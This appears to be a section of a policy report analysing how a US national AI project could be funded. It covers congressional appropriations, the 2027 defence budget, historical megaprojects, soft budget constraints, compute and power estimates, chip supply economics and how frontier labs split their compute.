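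In an emergency, Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation in the middle of the year, as it did in spring 2020, during the pandemic response that Aschenbrenner takes as his model for AI. Congress was more hesitant in November 2026, when a technical failure grounded flights across the country and the transportation secretary asked for $50.1 billion to rebuild air traffic control. *The Topline* (2026), an appropriations newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that both parties were sceptical and that senior members wanted to know the root cause before approving any money. Lawmakers could likewise ask what caused a frightening AI incident before they fund a response.

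Agencies can also move money they already hold, but they need legal authority to shift it between accounts. Congress caps the Pentagon's general authority to do this at several billion dollars a year. That could pay for a first cluster, but not one as large as a frontier lab's.

Classified programmes still need appropriations. Members of the relevant committees can read the details, but the public sees only a vague line in a larger account. The Senate's 2027 defence bill, for example, has $2.1 billion for a "classified adjustment" inside a satellite launch programme, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A classified budget could conceal what an AI project was doing, but probably not that the project existed. The energy and intelligence specialists interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a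 study by the national security firm Gladstone AI, all agreed that a project of this size would use too much electricity to hide.

### How three large projects got their money

Legislators weigh a perceived threat against other demands on the budget, and they also consider whose districts will benefit. Nothing in this process ties the sum to what a technology can do. The three projects in the table show how much funding can change for such reasons. All figures are approximate and not adjusted for inflation. They are appropriations, except those for the Manhattan Project, which are spending.

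| Year of funding | Manhattan Project | NASA in the Apollo years | Superconducting Super Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1942: $0.02bn | 1961: $1.0bn | 1988: $0.03bn |
| 2 | 1943: $0.34bn | 1962: $1.8bn | 1989: $0.10bn |
| 3 | 1944: $0.94bn | 1963: $3.7bn | 1990: $0.22bn |
| 4 | 1945: $0.61bn | 1964: $5.1bn | 1991: $0.24bn |
| 5 | 1946: $0.28bn | 1965: $5.3bn | 1992: $0.48bn |
| 6 | | 1966: $5.2bn | 1993: $0.52bn |
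| 7 | | 1967: $5.0bn | 1994: $0.64bn, to close it down |
| 8 | | 1968: $4.6bn | |
| 9 | | 1969: $4.0bn | |

Federal support for research on a nuclear chain reaction began in early 1940 with a grant of $6,000, more than a year after German chemists had discovered fission. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Spending rose almost sixtyfold between 1942 and 1944. New evidence about the physics contributed to the increase, as did the war and the fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

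The army paid for work on the bomb from broad accounts for engineering and war production. Congress had voted such large sums for the war that nobody outside the army needed to approve separate funding for it. As the cost grew, the secretary of war and his colleagues told three House leaders about the project in February 1944 and four senators in June, so Aschenbrenner's claim that Congress didn't know is slightly too strong. These seven legislators helped get the money approved without explaining it to other members. A modern president would find it harder to fund a project this way in peacetime, when the defence committees examine accounts line by line.

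Apollo, by contrast, had a public goal and a public deadline. In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit, President Kennedy asked Congress to support a moon landing. NASA's appropriation rose fivefold in three years. It peaked in fiscal 1965 and had fallen by about a quarter by 1969, the year of the landing.

Funding fell partly because NASA had built most of its factories and test stands by then and was moving from development to flight. But the Vietnam War and new social programmes were also competing for the money, and the cuts continued after the moon landing succeeded. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned moon missions. A company would have expected its revenue to rise after demonstrating such a product.

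The Super Collider was to be a particle accelerator in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. While the government was choosing a site, about half the states hoped to win it and had reason to support the project. Once Texas had won, most of them lost interest. By 1993, the estimate had passed $11 billion, the United States no longer had a Soviet rival, and Congress was looking for ways to reduce the deficit.

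In June 1993 the House saved the space station by one vote, then voted 280 to 150 against the collider the next day. The Senate wanted to keep it, but the House prevailed in October. By then the government had spent about $2 billion, and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. The collider's costs had grown and it had lost supporters, but physicists had not discovered anything that made it less worth building.

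These three famous cases show that the US government can multiply a project's budget within two or three years when leaders agree on a threat, and that it can withdraw support just as a project succeeds or when construction is half finished. They can't establish how often public budgets swing this much, and less famous programmes may have steadier funding. An AI project that became more capable every month would have no guarantee that its appropriation would grow too.

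### The 2027 budget request

The fiscal 2027 budget request, published in April 2026, would have raised the autonomous warfare group's funding from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. This appeared to be the biggest one-year rise for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The money was mainly for drones and autonomy rather than frontier AI models.

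The Pentagon asked separately for $29.5 billion for what it called the AI Arsenal, a set of highly secure, government-owned data centres with their own AI chips and supercomputers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that, according to an official, the infrastructure would also serve the rest of the federal government. At the time, the department was working to bring commercial AI models into military operations. The data centres would increase the compute that the state owns, but the plan doesn't describe a government attempt to build the most capable model.

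MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives another total, $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, and MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* reports a procurement request of $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure". The larger sum may cover several years and may include the smaller ones, so adding them would probably count some money twice.

Nearly all the drone money, and the $46 billion, depended on a second bill outside the regular budget. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending laws by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Republicans had used it to add about $150 billion for defence in the previous budget cycle. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said reconciliation money gave the department more flexibility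 over when to commit it, which suits technologies that change quickly. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) called the choice a gamble and noted that the increase might last only a year.

The gamble was going badly by the end of 2026. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators had doubted the plan as early as June. The House Appropriations Committee called it "risky and uncoordinated". In mid-November, lawmakers still had not advanced the bill, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was out of time for it, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*.

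Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the request into their own annual bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* says this would make the funding "stable, sustainable, and predictable". The autonomous warfare group would get an extra $3 billion. That is about 6% of the $53.6 billion the administration wanted from reconciliation, but more than thirteen times the group's entire 2026 budget. It is unclear whether the $69 billion includes any of the AI Arsenal.

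None of this is law yet, and as far as the public record shows, Congress has enacted no money for the AI Arsenal. By Akin's count in late November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate had passed none. The stopgap expires on 11 December. The outgoing Congress could still pass a full budget, and the Congressional Research Service's *Enactment of Appropriations Measures During Lame Duck Sessions* (2024) finds that Congress has passed at least some spending laws in most post-election sessions since the early 1990s.

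### What the next Congress might fund

Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. An earlier issue of Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) put them at 255 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, based on races called by mid-November. Rosa DeLauro and Patty Murray are set to lead the two appropriations committees. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump's signature.

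The defence budget will probably be smaller than the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted. Coons expected the final total to be closer to $1 trillion. Some Democrats want to use the spending law to end the war in Iran, and the parties are hundreds of billions of dollars apart on how to divide money between defence and everything else. A new computing programme of $30 billion or more would have to win approval amid these disputes without an established group of legislators supporting it.

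Concern about AI has grown, but it isn't producing demands for a state project. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The leading proposals in Congress would constrain developers. In 2024, the U.S.-China Commission treated a foreign rival as a reason to spend, but if legislators come to see the technology itself as the threat, they may restrict AI development rather than pay for it.

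That could change after one serious event, such as proof that China had taken the lead. The Manhattan Project and Apollo show that past budgets are a poor guide to future ones once leaders agree they are in a race. But nothing in the debate of late 2026 suggests that the incoming Congress is ready to replace private capital.

### Why it can be hard to stop funding a bad project

The Super Collider ended because Congress was willing to write off what it had spent. Economists have studied the opposite failure more closely, in which funders keep rescuing an organisation. János Kornai, who studied socialist economies, said that an organisation has a "soft budget constraint" if it expects a rescue whenever it runs out of money. The constraint is hard if the organisation knows that no rescue will come.

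Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, apply this idea to research. Their model begins with projects that nobody can yet tell apart. Some are cheap to finish and others are expensive. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, set out its stages. A funder pays I₁ for research, during which the innovator learns which type the project is, but the funder doesn't. The funder then pays I₂ for development. A cheap project is finished at that point, while an expensive one needs a further payment, I₃. Either type earns R with probability p. The model assumes that

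pR > I₁ + I₂

so a cheap project is worth doing, and that

I₃ < pR < I₁ + I₂ + I₃

so an expensive project isn't worth starting but is worth finishing once the first two payments have gone.

Suppose that research costs $10 million, development costs $40 million and the expected revenue is $70 million. A cheap project makes a profit of $20 million. An expensive one needs another $40 million, so it costs $90 million and loses $20 million. But by the time the funder discovers this, it has already spent $50 million, so it pays the remaining $40 million because it expects to earn $70 million in return.

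The innovator can anticipate this. Finishing a project brings prestige and perhaps promotion, so an innovator who learns during research that the project is expensive has no reason to admit it. If the funder could credibly refuse the last payment, the innovator would stop after the research stage, and the loss would be only $10 million.

Now suppose that 40% of projects are cheap. The average project is worth

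0.4 × $20m − 0.6 × $10m = $2m

to a funder who can refuse, and

0.4 × $20m − 0.6 × $20m = −$4m

to one who can't. The first should start the whole batch and drop the failures early, but the second should turn it down. With these numbers, a funder with a hard constraint needs only a third of projects to be cheap to break even, while one with a soft constraint needs half.

Private markets have a hard constraint in this model because several investors share the decision. They know different things or can hold out against one another, so a rescue is difficult to arrange. A state that controls all the money can always arrange one, so it tries to identify bad projects before they start, using committees and expert reviews. Qian and Xu find that this screening delays research and rejects some promising projects. The harm is greatest when little is known in advance and the first stage of research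 is cheap, because trying many ideas and abandoning most of them works best under those conditions. An earlier version, *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies* (Qian and Xu, 1992), adds that a centralised economy may also run fewer research projects in parallel.

Maskin and Xu use the theory to explain why centrally planned economies did well in nuclear and aerospace technology but poorly in computers. They argue that officials could judge aerospace proposals in advance because engineers understood the basic physics of flight from the outset, while computing was too new for that. The comparison fits the theory but can't prove it, because Soviet computer makers also lacked customers who could buy from someone else, which might explain much of the failure.

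A project to buy a larger cluster looks more like an aerospace project. Developers have found fairly regular relationships between training compute and model performance. Officials can check chip prices, the electricity supply and the contractor's record before they commit money. If compute were the only important input, the theory would give little reason to expect a state project to waste more than a private one.

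Aschenbrenner credits better algorithms with about half of the growth in effective compute. Many ideas for better training methods are cheap to test and hard to judge beforehand, and Qian and Xu expect advance screening to do the most damage under those conditions. A national project could buy an enormous cluster efficiently and still waste much of it if a review board had to approve every experiment, or if the project backed one method for too long.

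Reusable chips reduce the problem. The model assumes earlier spending can't be recovered, but a cluster is still valuable after an experiment fails. In the example above, finishing the expensive project earned $30 million more than the remaining cost. If another team could use the same chips to produce $35 million of value, the funder would do better to stop. A project with more good ideas than compute would always have this incentive to stop weaker work, even with a single source of money. It would still need a director who was free to end work that influential people supported.

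Congress is also a poor match for the all-powerful funder in the model, because hundreds of legislators share the decision. They ended the collider after about $2 billion of spending, so a divided legislature can impose a hard budget constraint, but it doesn't choose very well which projects to stop. Legislators can stop a project because of the state it is in, such as Texas, whereas private investors with good judgement stop one because they expect to lose money on it.

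### Gladstone's plan to split the bill

Harris and Harris tried to keep private money in a national project because they doubted that the government could pay for everything. In 2025 the large cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure, mostly for AI, which Harris and Harris put at almost 20% of Congress's annual appropriations. The comparison is now less favourable to the government. Wachter and Wachter's forecast of spending by five firms in 2027 comes to about $1.1 trillion, roughly as much as the Senate's whole defence bill.

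Harris and Harris would let investors keep paying for making AI more capable. Those investors would receive the profits from any model the project developed and could sell securely. Shares might depend on each lab's value when the labs merged, and tax advantages could attract more capital. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping AI systems under control, which investors have little reason to fund.

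They suggest making the Energy Department the responsible agency but limiting its role to supervision. Most of the specialists they interviewed, including some inside government, thought officials would manage such a project badly day to day. This division of labour also fits Qian and Xu's theory, because it leaves the uncertain research to people with their own money at risk.

Congress would still have to appropriate the public share. Harris and Harris want no-year funding for it, so that stopgap spending bills can't freeze the work every autumn, but they concede that legislators dislike giving up annual control. They also think Congress might fund much more after AI had shown abilities comparable to weapons of mass destruction, but they argue that by then it would probably be too late to build a project with reasonable security.

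The plan's main weakness is that its two funders, investors and the government, want different things. Investors earn a return only if the project sells something, and security officials decide whether it may. If they withhold every powerful model, the profits disappear, and investors will stop paying unless the government promises to compensate them. That promise would put the cost of research back on the public budget. Officials who know this may feel pressure to approve a sale they would otherwise refuse.

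## How much compute a government budget could buy

Past national projects give some idea of how much a government might spend on AI without private investors. Berg and Ho calculated how much compute the United States could buy today with the share of its economy that it once spent on the atomic bomb and on the space programme. They concluded in July 2025 that a national project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

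### From a share of GDP to a training run

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Berg and Ho calculate that the same share of GDP in 2025 would be $122 billion. NASA's budget peaked at 0.8% of GDP during the Apollo years, equivalent to $244 billion in 2025, but that covers the whole agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the peak of Apollo itself at 0.4%, so a budget based on Apollo alone would be half as large.

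Berg and Ho use the larger sum and assume that the government spends it every year for three years. The number of operations in the training run, C, is then

C = B × h × (1 + g + g²) × E × T × u × k

| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| B | $244bn | Budget in each of the three years |
| h | 0.8 | Share of the budget spent on hardware |
| g | 1.3 | Yearly growth in the computing power a dollar buys |
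| E | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | Operations per second per dollar for an H100 |
| T | 8.64 million | Seconds in 100 days |
| u | 0.4 | Share of its theoretical speed that a chip achieves in practice |
| k | 2 | Gain in speed from calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones |

The first three terms come to $779 billion of hardware at 2025 prices. At the implied price of about $45,000 per H100, this buys the equivalent of about 17 million H100s, which perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would buy half as many operations.

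Several of these assumptions favour the project. Every chip is used for the same run, leaving none for experiments. The chips bought in the third year provide 42% of the computing power, and they all have to be running when the 100 days begin. The budget also has to stay at its peak for three years. NASA's did, from 1964 to 1967, but spending in the Manhattan Project's three most expensive years averaged only about two-thirds of its peak. Berg and Ho add that developers prepare for a very large run with a series of smaller ones, which take time however much money is available.

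Berg and Ho's other method uses projected Nvidia sales instead of a government budget. They start with the $99 billion of AI hardware already in the United States in mid-2025 and add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the country would have 27 million H100-equivalents. They say these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, although the values of u and k in the table give about 1.8 × 10²⁹.

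The two methods give similar answers because $244 billion a year is roughly what Berg and Ho expected private buyers to spend on hardware anyway. Their national project's advantage comes largely from using the country's chips for a single training run.

### The same budget in 2026

Private spending has since grown much faster than Berg and Ho projected. In May 2026, Epoch AI put worldwide capital expenditure on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. The two historical budgets in the table are based on the US GDP this implies, about $33 trillion. The company figures are the firms' own guidance from October, as collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

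| Yearly spending on assets | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Budget at the Manhattan Project's peak share | $130bn | 0.4% |
| Budget at NASA's peak share | $260bn | 0.8% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220bn | 0.7% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740bn | 2.2% |
| AI capital expenditure worldwide | about $1,000bn | 3% |

A NASA-sized budget would be about a quarter of what the industry spends. It would only slightly exceed Amazon's capital expenditure, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. SpaceX, which owns xAI, may also come to spend more than such a budget. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, says that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Tennessee data centres in 2027. That is more than three times its planned investment for 2026, so the spending may well be delayed.

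The company totals overstate spending on AI in the United States, because they include data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, uses the national accounts instead. American businesses' investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. If AI accounts for the whole increase, the boom is worth about 1.2% of GDP, or $400 billion a year. A NASA-sized budget would be about two-thirds of that, a smaller gap than the company totals show.

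On either measure, a merged American project would have more chips than Berg and Ho expected. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which would be about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If the American stock doubles or triples in 2026, as Epoch AI's growth estimates suggest, it will pass 27 million one year earlier than Berg and Ho projected. Some of the difference arises because they left out Google's chips.

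### Buying chips and renting them

The $260 billion is about five times the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but it would not necessarily buy five times as much compute. OpenAI mostly rents, so its $50 billion pays for one year's use of chips that other companies bought, whereas the state would own its chips for as long as they were useful.

The yearly rent on an asset that costs P, lasts n years and has to earn its owner a return of r is

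rent = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Berg and Ho assume that chips last four years, and Google depreciates its servers over about six. If the owner wants a 10% annual return, a $260 billion purchase is equivalent to a rental bill of $60 billion to $82 billion a year. One year's budget would therefore provide about 1.2 to 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI's 2026 bill pays for, even though the budget is about five times that bill.

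The state's advantage would grow if it kept buying chips. After three such budgets, it would have chips that would cost $180 billion to $246 billion a year to rent. But OpenAI's compute bill tripled in 2026, and if it tripled again in 2027, it would reach $150 billion before the state had made its second purchase. A NASA-sized budget would therefore give a project more compute than any lab that didn't grow, but the project could easily still have less than a lab that did.

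### New money and merged compute

At the usual growth rate of about fourfold a year, Berg and Ho's two-year acceleration amounts to a 16-fold increase in compute. Merging the private companies' compute accounts for a factor of four or five, or about one year's growth. The remaining factor of three or four comes from new money and from using a larger share of the compute for one training run.

Epoch AI's later estimates suggest a slightly smaller gain from merging. At the end of 2025, xAI had 0.6 to 0.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind probably had just under two million, and Meta's AI lab had roughly one million. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic brings the total to about 6.5 million, slightly less than four times what OpenAI had alone. A project that also took over all the other AI chips running in the United States could have had about 11 million.

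New money would have a much smaller effect. If American buyers account for 70% of worldwide spending, they spend about $700 billion a year, and another $260 billion would increase that by 37%. Even if the public money displaced no private spending and continued long enough to make the country's whole stock of chips 37% larger, the gain would equal less than three months of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

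A state project that bought its own chips without merging companies would struggle to take the lead. If it received $260 billion a year from 2027 to 2029, then under Berg and Ho's other assumptions, including a 30% yearly improvement in compute per dollar, it could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations at the end of 2029. The largest private runs would reach about 3.6 × 10²⁹ by then if they grew fourfold a year from Grok 3's size in early 2025. Private growth may well slow before 2029, in which case the state project's run could match or slightly exceed the largest private ones.

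In both calculations, the power to combine existing chips would give a government more compute than the appropriation would. A merger also needs continued funding, because chips wear out or become obsolete. If the private owners of the merged chips stopped investing, a $260 billion budget would replace barely a third of their yearly spending.

### How much power the chips need

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City's average consumption. They conclude that power would not limit the project much, because 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants were already due to open in 2027.

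That estimate looks much too low. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and at that ratio 27 million would need 30 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, but at the 40% yearly improvement Berg and Ho assume, even halving the requirement would take two years.

The likely cause is the factor of 0.4, which they apply to electricity as well as to speed. A chip that performs 40% of its theoretical operations uses more than 40% of its maximum power, because it also uses electricity to move data and keep its memory running. The site also needs enough capacity for the moments when every chip is busy. Without the factor of 0.4, the estimate rises to 18.5 gigawatts.

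Construction costs give a similar figure. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that an AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt, about two-thirds of it for IT equipment. At that price, three budgets of $244 billion each would pay for about 18 gigawatts.

The project could afford the electricity supply. Berg and Ho put the cost of generating capacity at about $8 billion, and even two and a half times that would be less than a tenth of one year's budget. But the project would now need more than twice the new gas capacity they counted on, and much of the capacity they counted on already had customers. They considered a single site because that is the hardest case. Spreading the training run over several sites would make it easier to find power but would require moving data between them.

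### What money can't speed up much

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimates that developers wait about a year longer for compute with each tenfold increase in scale. Tens of thousands of chips take about six months to arrive. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. A developer who wants to invest around $300 billion in compute may need new chip factories (fabs), which take four to five years.

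According to Epoch AI, these delays matter most for private investors because they prefer to invest in steps. They pay for one increase, wait to see what the resulting model earns, and then decide on the next. A government that had already committed to the full plan could order everything at the start. This is the best argument that public money could speed up scaling as well as pay for chips, and Epoch AI mentions a national project as one way to shorten the delays.

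So far, though, investors have been less cautious than this account suggests, and companies are already ordering chips years before they know what the chips will earn. In the analysis, OpenAI's compute spending grows about 2.2-fold a year, and the company planned to triple it in 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, three and a half times a NASA-sized budget.

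They also have strong reasons to build quickly. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, calculate that a year's delay costs the owner of a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A large American project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, though OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 13.

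Public money can move more slowly, as the European Union shows. In June 2025, when the first Nvidia chips arrived in Abilene, the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its publicly supported "AI gigafactories". By December, Abilene had about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, while the Commission was still preparing a formal call for proposals. Construction of the gigafactories had not begun by June 2026. The comparison is harsh, since the Commission has to balance many countries' interests and a wartime project would not. But a large budget doesn't guarantee an early start, as the time needed for an American appropriation also suggests.

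A government can do more to reduce delays by using its legal powers. The Defense Production Act lets it put its own orders first, and Berg and Ho note that officials used the act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating. Government can also shorten permitting and connect a site to the grid sooner. These powers cost little, and a state could use them for private data centres as well as its own. But they can't create a fab, so a priority order speeds up one project by delaying other customers.

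### More chips, or the same chips at a higher price

Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave out a national project's effect on chip prices. That omission matters a great deal in 2026, because supply is already tight enough to have raised rental prices. In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

How much the public money adds depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage increase in the number of chips produced when the price rises by 1%. Suppose private buyers worldwide spend $1 trillion a year and keep doing so after the state enters the market with $260 billion. The table gives the results as percentages of the number of chips that would be made without the project.

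| Elasticity of supply | Price rise | Chips the project gets | Newly produced | Taken from private buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output can't change) | 26% | 21% | 0% | 21% |
| 1 | 12% | 23% | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 6% | 25% | 19% | 6% |

The project gets a similar number of chips in every case, but the chips come from different sources. In the first year or two, when manufacturers can't expand much, the outcome would be close to the top row, and nearly every chip would be one that a company had wanted. After several years, with new fabs open, it would be closer to the bottom row. A country that cares only about its own project might not mind the difference, but total AI research speeds up only if chips move to better uses or manufacturers make more of them.

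Economists call the displacement of private spending crowding out. Austan Goolsbee studied how it affects the market for researchers in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a physicist. Goolsbee found that increases in federal research funding substantially raised scientists' and engineers' pay, particularly in defence-related fields. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such funding achieves could be 30 to 50% too high. Companies that got no public money also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford less research.

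Frontier AI fits that description well because few people have experience with very large training runs. A national project could outbid the labs for them, but it couldn't quickly train more. If it merged the labs, it would employ most of these people itself and avoid a bidding war.

Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found the opposite effect in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019). When public research funding rose by 10%, private research spending rose by about 5%, and firms hired more researchers as well as paying them more. The study covered industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual French firms. Governments often fund research in industries that are already doing well, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The economists therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on politics and military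 threats than on an industry's prospects.

Public money can draw in private money in this way when it pays for laboratories and knowledge that a company can also use for commercial products. If a firm has already developed an engine for the air force, developing one for airlines costs it less. The result therefore supports expecting the same effect if the state funds several AI companies and lets them sell what they make. It is much weaker evidence about a closed national project, which would leave few independent companies to invest and few products for them to sell.

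Both studies can be right, because Goolsbee's concerns how much of the public money goes into higher pay and the later one concerns how firms adjust their own budgets. Neither involves public spending equal to a quarter of a global industry that is already short of its main input. With chips scarce, crowding out seems more likely at first, and crowding in could follow if the state let companies use the results.

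### Who would pay for the next chip factory

Chip manufacturers build fabs because they expect years of sales. Most of those expected sales are now to commercial customers. Klein finds that investment further up the supply chain is rising because AI chips and memory are scarce. A government that closed AI to the public would remove some of the demand that leads manufacturers to build the fabs for its own future chips.

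To take an extreme case, suppose the United States stopped all commercial spending on AI and replaced it with a $260 billion project. The world's yearly spending would fall from $1 trillion to about $560 billion, of which $300 billion would come from buyers abroad. The actual drop would be smaller, because companies would still want chips for advertising, video and science. Even so, manufacturers that had expanded for a growing market would suddenly have too much capacity.

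Suppressing commercial demand might at first give the project more compute for its money, perhaps for two or three years. Fabs with idle production lines would offer lower prices, and the closed businesses would have millions of used chips to sell.

Later the effect would reverse. Manufacturers with spare capacity wouldn't start new fabs, and fewer fabs started in 2028 would mean fewer chips in 2032. Fewer buyers would also share the cost of developing each new generation of chips. The project would then have to finance new fabs itself or promise to buy their output for many years.

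A manufacturer might doubt such a promise. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large plants that industry considered too risky. The programme ended in 1986, after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration showed little enthusiasm for it. A company that spent five years building a fab for one government customer would run the risk that the next administration might not want the chips.

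A short project could ignore this problem. If takeoff took two years, the project would mostly use chips from existing fabs, and what happened in 2032 would hardly matter. If takeoff took ten years, a state that had shut down the commercial market would need to spend much closer to the industry's $1 trillion a year to keep its chip supply growing.

### Can private investors simply outspend the state?

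Berg and Ho wrote when an Apollo-sized budget still looked like a large addition to private spending. Anyone proposing one now has to explain why the state should pay for what investors are already funding on a larger scale. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American AI build-out will cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total. That is a larger share of the economy than the country's canal, railway or motorway booms took, and about nine times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

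FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to the Genesis Mission, an amount that the five largest private spenders together spend in four and a half hours.

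A state could spend more on AI than it has on past programmes. The US defence budget is already around 3% of GDP, and Congress appropriated far more than that in its response to Covid. If legislators saw AI as a comparable emergency, they could match the whole industry's spending for a year or more. They would then run short of chips, power and experienced staff long before they ran out of money.

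Private funding also has limits, some of which have begun to appear. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates that the five firms spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations covered its spending. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more.

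Those figures are a sign of strain, not collapse. The firms can still borrow, and none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies between May and July planned to cut their AI budgets. Leases, joint ventures and private loans can raise more money, as similar deals have for Anthropic's chips. But Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements add debt and make it harder to see who would take the losses if a big tenant stopped paying.

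Public money would make the most difference if private funding fell sharply. A $260 billion budget added to the present boom would be about a fifth of total spending and would drive up prices. If private spending fell by half, the same budget would replace about half of the loss, and suppliers would have chips to spare. But legislators would have to approve it just after investors had decided that AI wasn't worth the money.

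## How much compute is freed when there are no customers

A state project could use a larger share of its compute for research than a company does, because it would have no customers to serve. The size of the gain depends on how much of their compute companies now use for customers. At Anthropic, outside users took at most about a third of the compute in the first half of 2026, so there is less to free than one might expect.

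### Four uses of the same chips

A frontier lab uses nearly all its chips in four ways. Researchers run experiments to test a new training method or mix of data, usually on a smaller model than the one they hope to improve. The lab also does the final training runs that produce the models it releases. Other chips run internal AI workers, which are copies of the lab's own models that write code, launch experiments and check the results. The fourth use is running models for customers.

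Inference means running a trained model, whether to serve customers, to run internal AI workers or as part of training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model uses inference to attempt a task many times, and the developers adjust it to favour the attempts that succeeded. The share of a lab's compute that goes to inference can therefore be much larger than the share that serves customers.

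Experiments take more compute than the finished models do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $2 billion on inference for users. Most of the other $5 billion went to experiments and models that the public never saw, and only a minority went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

Internal AI workers have probably become a bigger item since then. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. In its accounts, the company counts the agents' compute as research, along with training and experiments.

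### What customers use and what they pay for

The best figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's prospectus. Tom's Hardware used it to estimate how the company's compute bill divides.

| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12bn (5%) | $0.64bn (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn (51%) | $5.93bn (66%) |
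| Total | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |

The customer figures are upper limits, since the reported cost of serving customers may include more than compute. The research row also includes Anthropic employees' use of Claude for ordinary office work.

Revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, while the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. Better hardware and software probably explain part of the difference. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did nearly twice as much of this work. Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve, which held its serving costs down.

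In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had 2% of its revenue, about $23 million, left after paying for serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. That would have covered only a fiftieth of its research compute. Customers used up to 44% of the chips and contributed almost no money to research, though they gave investors a reason to keep funding the company.

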